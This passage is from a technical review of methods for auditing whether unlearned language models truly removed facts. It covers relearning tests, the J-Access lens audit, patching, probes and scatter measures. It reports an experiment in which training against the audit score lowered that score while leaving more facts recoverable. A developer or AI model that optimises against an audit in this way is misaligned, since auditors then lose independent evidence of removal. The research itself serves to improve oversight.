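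A failed attempt at relearning is harder to interpret. The auditor may have used too few steps or the wrong format. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to take fewer examples when the examples were in the same format as the unlearning data. Unlearning may also have damaged the model's general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, but versions whose hidden states had also changed a lot on general text regained little because their general behaviour had collapsed. An auditor can check for this by trying to teach the model unrelated new facts. If it can't learn those either, its failure to relearn the old ones is no evidence of removal.

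Comparing gains between models that start at different levels is also misleading. A model that goes from 50% to 60% gains less than one that goes from 30% to 55%, but ends with higher accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore recommends comparing accuracy on held-out questions after fine-tuning.

### Forecasting which models will relearn

Song and colleagues tested whether a readout of the hidden states can predict the result of a relearning test, using J-Access, an audit built on the Jacobian lens. They asked an unlearned model questions that pointed to a forgotten author without naming them, and kept the questions on which the model didn't produce the name. They counted how often part of the name was among the lens's top ten tokens anywhere in a band of middle and later layers. The J-Access score is the share of the signal remaining, calculated from these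 access rates with the previous section's formula. If the rates on the same questions are 40% for the original model, 4% for the retain-only model and 29% for the unlearned one, the score is 25/36, or 0.69. The retain-only rate is essential here because looking for several tokens at several layers and positions makes accidental hits likely.

Song and colleagues applied the audit to 398 public models that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors by eight methods. The median score was 0.69. Access was above the retain-only level in 85% of the models, and significantly so in 73% after correction for multiple tests. Medians by method ranged from 0.00 for NPO to 1.00 for ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers. The readout didn't respond to invented authors the models had never seen, and higher scores correlated with less erasure as measured by patching (rank correlation −0.72). But the main version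 of the audit tests for the author's name, so a high score doesn't show that the model still has a particular fact about the author.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. A fact counted as revived if the overlap between the model's answer and the right one rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half. To calculate excess revival, they subtracted the revival rate of a retain-only model given the same fine-tuning. The J-Access score before this fine-tuning had a rank correlation of +0.35 with excess revival and −0.70 with the number of steps to recovery. Recovery meant reaching half of the original model's average answer probability, so the second correlation may partly reflect that models that start closer to that level tend to reach it sooner.

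Within single methods, the audit's correlation with revival averaged +0.45, rising to +0.71 when the audit also tested for words from the answers. But the correlation was only +0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of their outputs, which are the ones an auditor most needs to tell apart because the others have already failed.

The audit couldn't predict which facts would return. Its AUROC for individual facts was 0.504, and the best predictor, the model's probability of giving the answer before fine-tuning, reached only 0.582. One explanation from Song and colleagues is that unlearning often blocks a route that many facts share, so fine-tuning on a few facts reopens it for the rest. A good score for the whole model doesn't justify promising a person that their own record won't return.

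### When the audit becomes a training target

Song and colleagues also trained models to lower their J-Access score during unlearning. The first three rows of the table average three training runs each. The other four rows show ordinary unlearned models that patching had classified as deeply or shallowly erased.

| Model | J-Access | Patching score | General ability | Facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
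| No penalty on the score | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | – | 0.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | – | 69.5% |

The penalty improved the audit result, but more facts came back after fine-tuning. The patching score hardly changed, which suggests that training had made the name harder to read with the lens without deleting anything more. This is a small experiment with one audit and three settings, and the patching score doesn't explain why more facts came back. Still, a developer who selects or trains models on an audit score can no longer use that score as independent evidence of removal. An outside auditor should ask which measures the developer optimised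 and include at least one that the developer did not optimise.

The table also shows that J-Access can be misleading even without such training. The shallow gradient-difference model and the model trained without a penalty had similar J-Access scores, but 80% of facts revived in the first and 28% in the second. Their patching scores, 0.34 and 0.75, reflected this difference better.

Training against a probe doesn't always make relearning easier. PARS, an unlearning method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly refits their decoders at several layers and trains the model to defeat them. On news articles, the model's verbatim recall after relearning was 26.8, compared with 39.5 or more for every other method. They claim a 61% reduction relative to SAM, but their results give 35%. On TOFU, PARS had the lowest score before relearning, at 13.0 against 18.6 for NPO, but both rose to 20.4 afterwards.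 Refitting the decoders may make it less likely that information remains in a form they can't read, but the TOFU result is a reason to test for relearning as well.

The RMU rows may help explain why studies disagree about that method. Goel and colleagues found that RMU left the least residual information of the methods they tested. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that its signal for recognising deleted material fell to the level of unknown material, most completely under RMU. Yet the median RMU model in Song and colleagues' audit scored 0.88, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found severe leakage with their decoder. If RMU can erase deeply or shallowly depending on its settings, an audit result for one RMU model doesn't apply to another. The deeply erased model may also have lost general ability, which the comparison doesn't measure.

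### How scattered the hidden states are

A newer audit needs no probe or reference model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) take a question about a concept, replace the identifying name, and subtract the altered question's hidden state from the original's. They expect the differences from many questions to point in similar directions if the model contains information about the concept, and to scatter if it doesn't. Their measures of scatter distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tested.

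After unlearning, more scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (rank correlation −0.51), but with more recovery when the attacker optimised the prompt (+0.45) or used steering (+0.48). Each figure uses a different measure of scatter, so the change of sign may reflect the measure as well as the attack. Without a retrained model for comparison, the results also don't show how much scatter genuine removal would produce. For now, high scatter can't count as evidence that a model is safe from recovery.

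### Which claim the results support

The table applies when the auditor has compared every result with a retain-only model, and the unlearned model still works and can learn unrelated facts normally. The probe predicts the deleted facts, not membership in the forget set. "Yes" means the test found clearly more in the unlearned model than in the retain-only model. For patching, this means the unlearned model's states preserve the answer better than the retain-only model's states do.

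| Probe | Patching | Relearning | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model has kept the information in a usable form, and brief fine-tuning restores it to the output. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The hidden states still contain usable information, but the fine-tuning tested did not restore it to the output. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The information survived in a form that the original model's later layers can't use, and fine-tuning can restore it. |
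| Yes | No | No | Some information about the facts is linearly readable, but there is no evidence that the model can use it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The probe gave a false pass, and the information is both usable and recoverable. |
| No | Yes | No | The probe gave a false pass, but the fine-tuning tested did not restore the information to the output. |
| No | No | Yes | The model kept something that both internal tests missed. |
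| No | No | No | The results are consistent with removal, for the facts, wordings, layers, tokens and amount of fine-tuning tested. |
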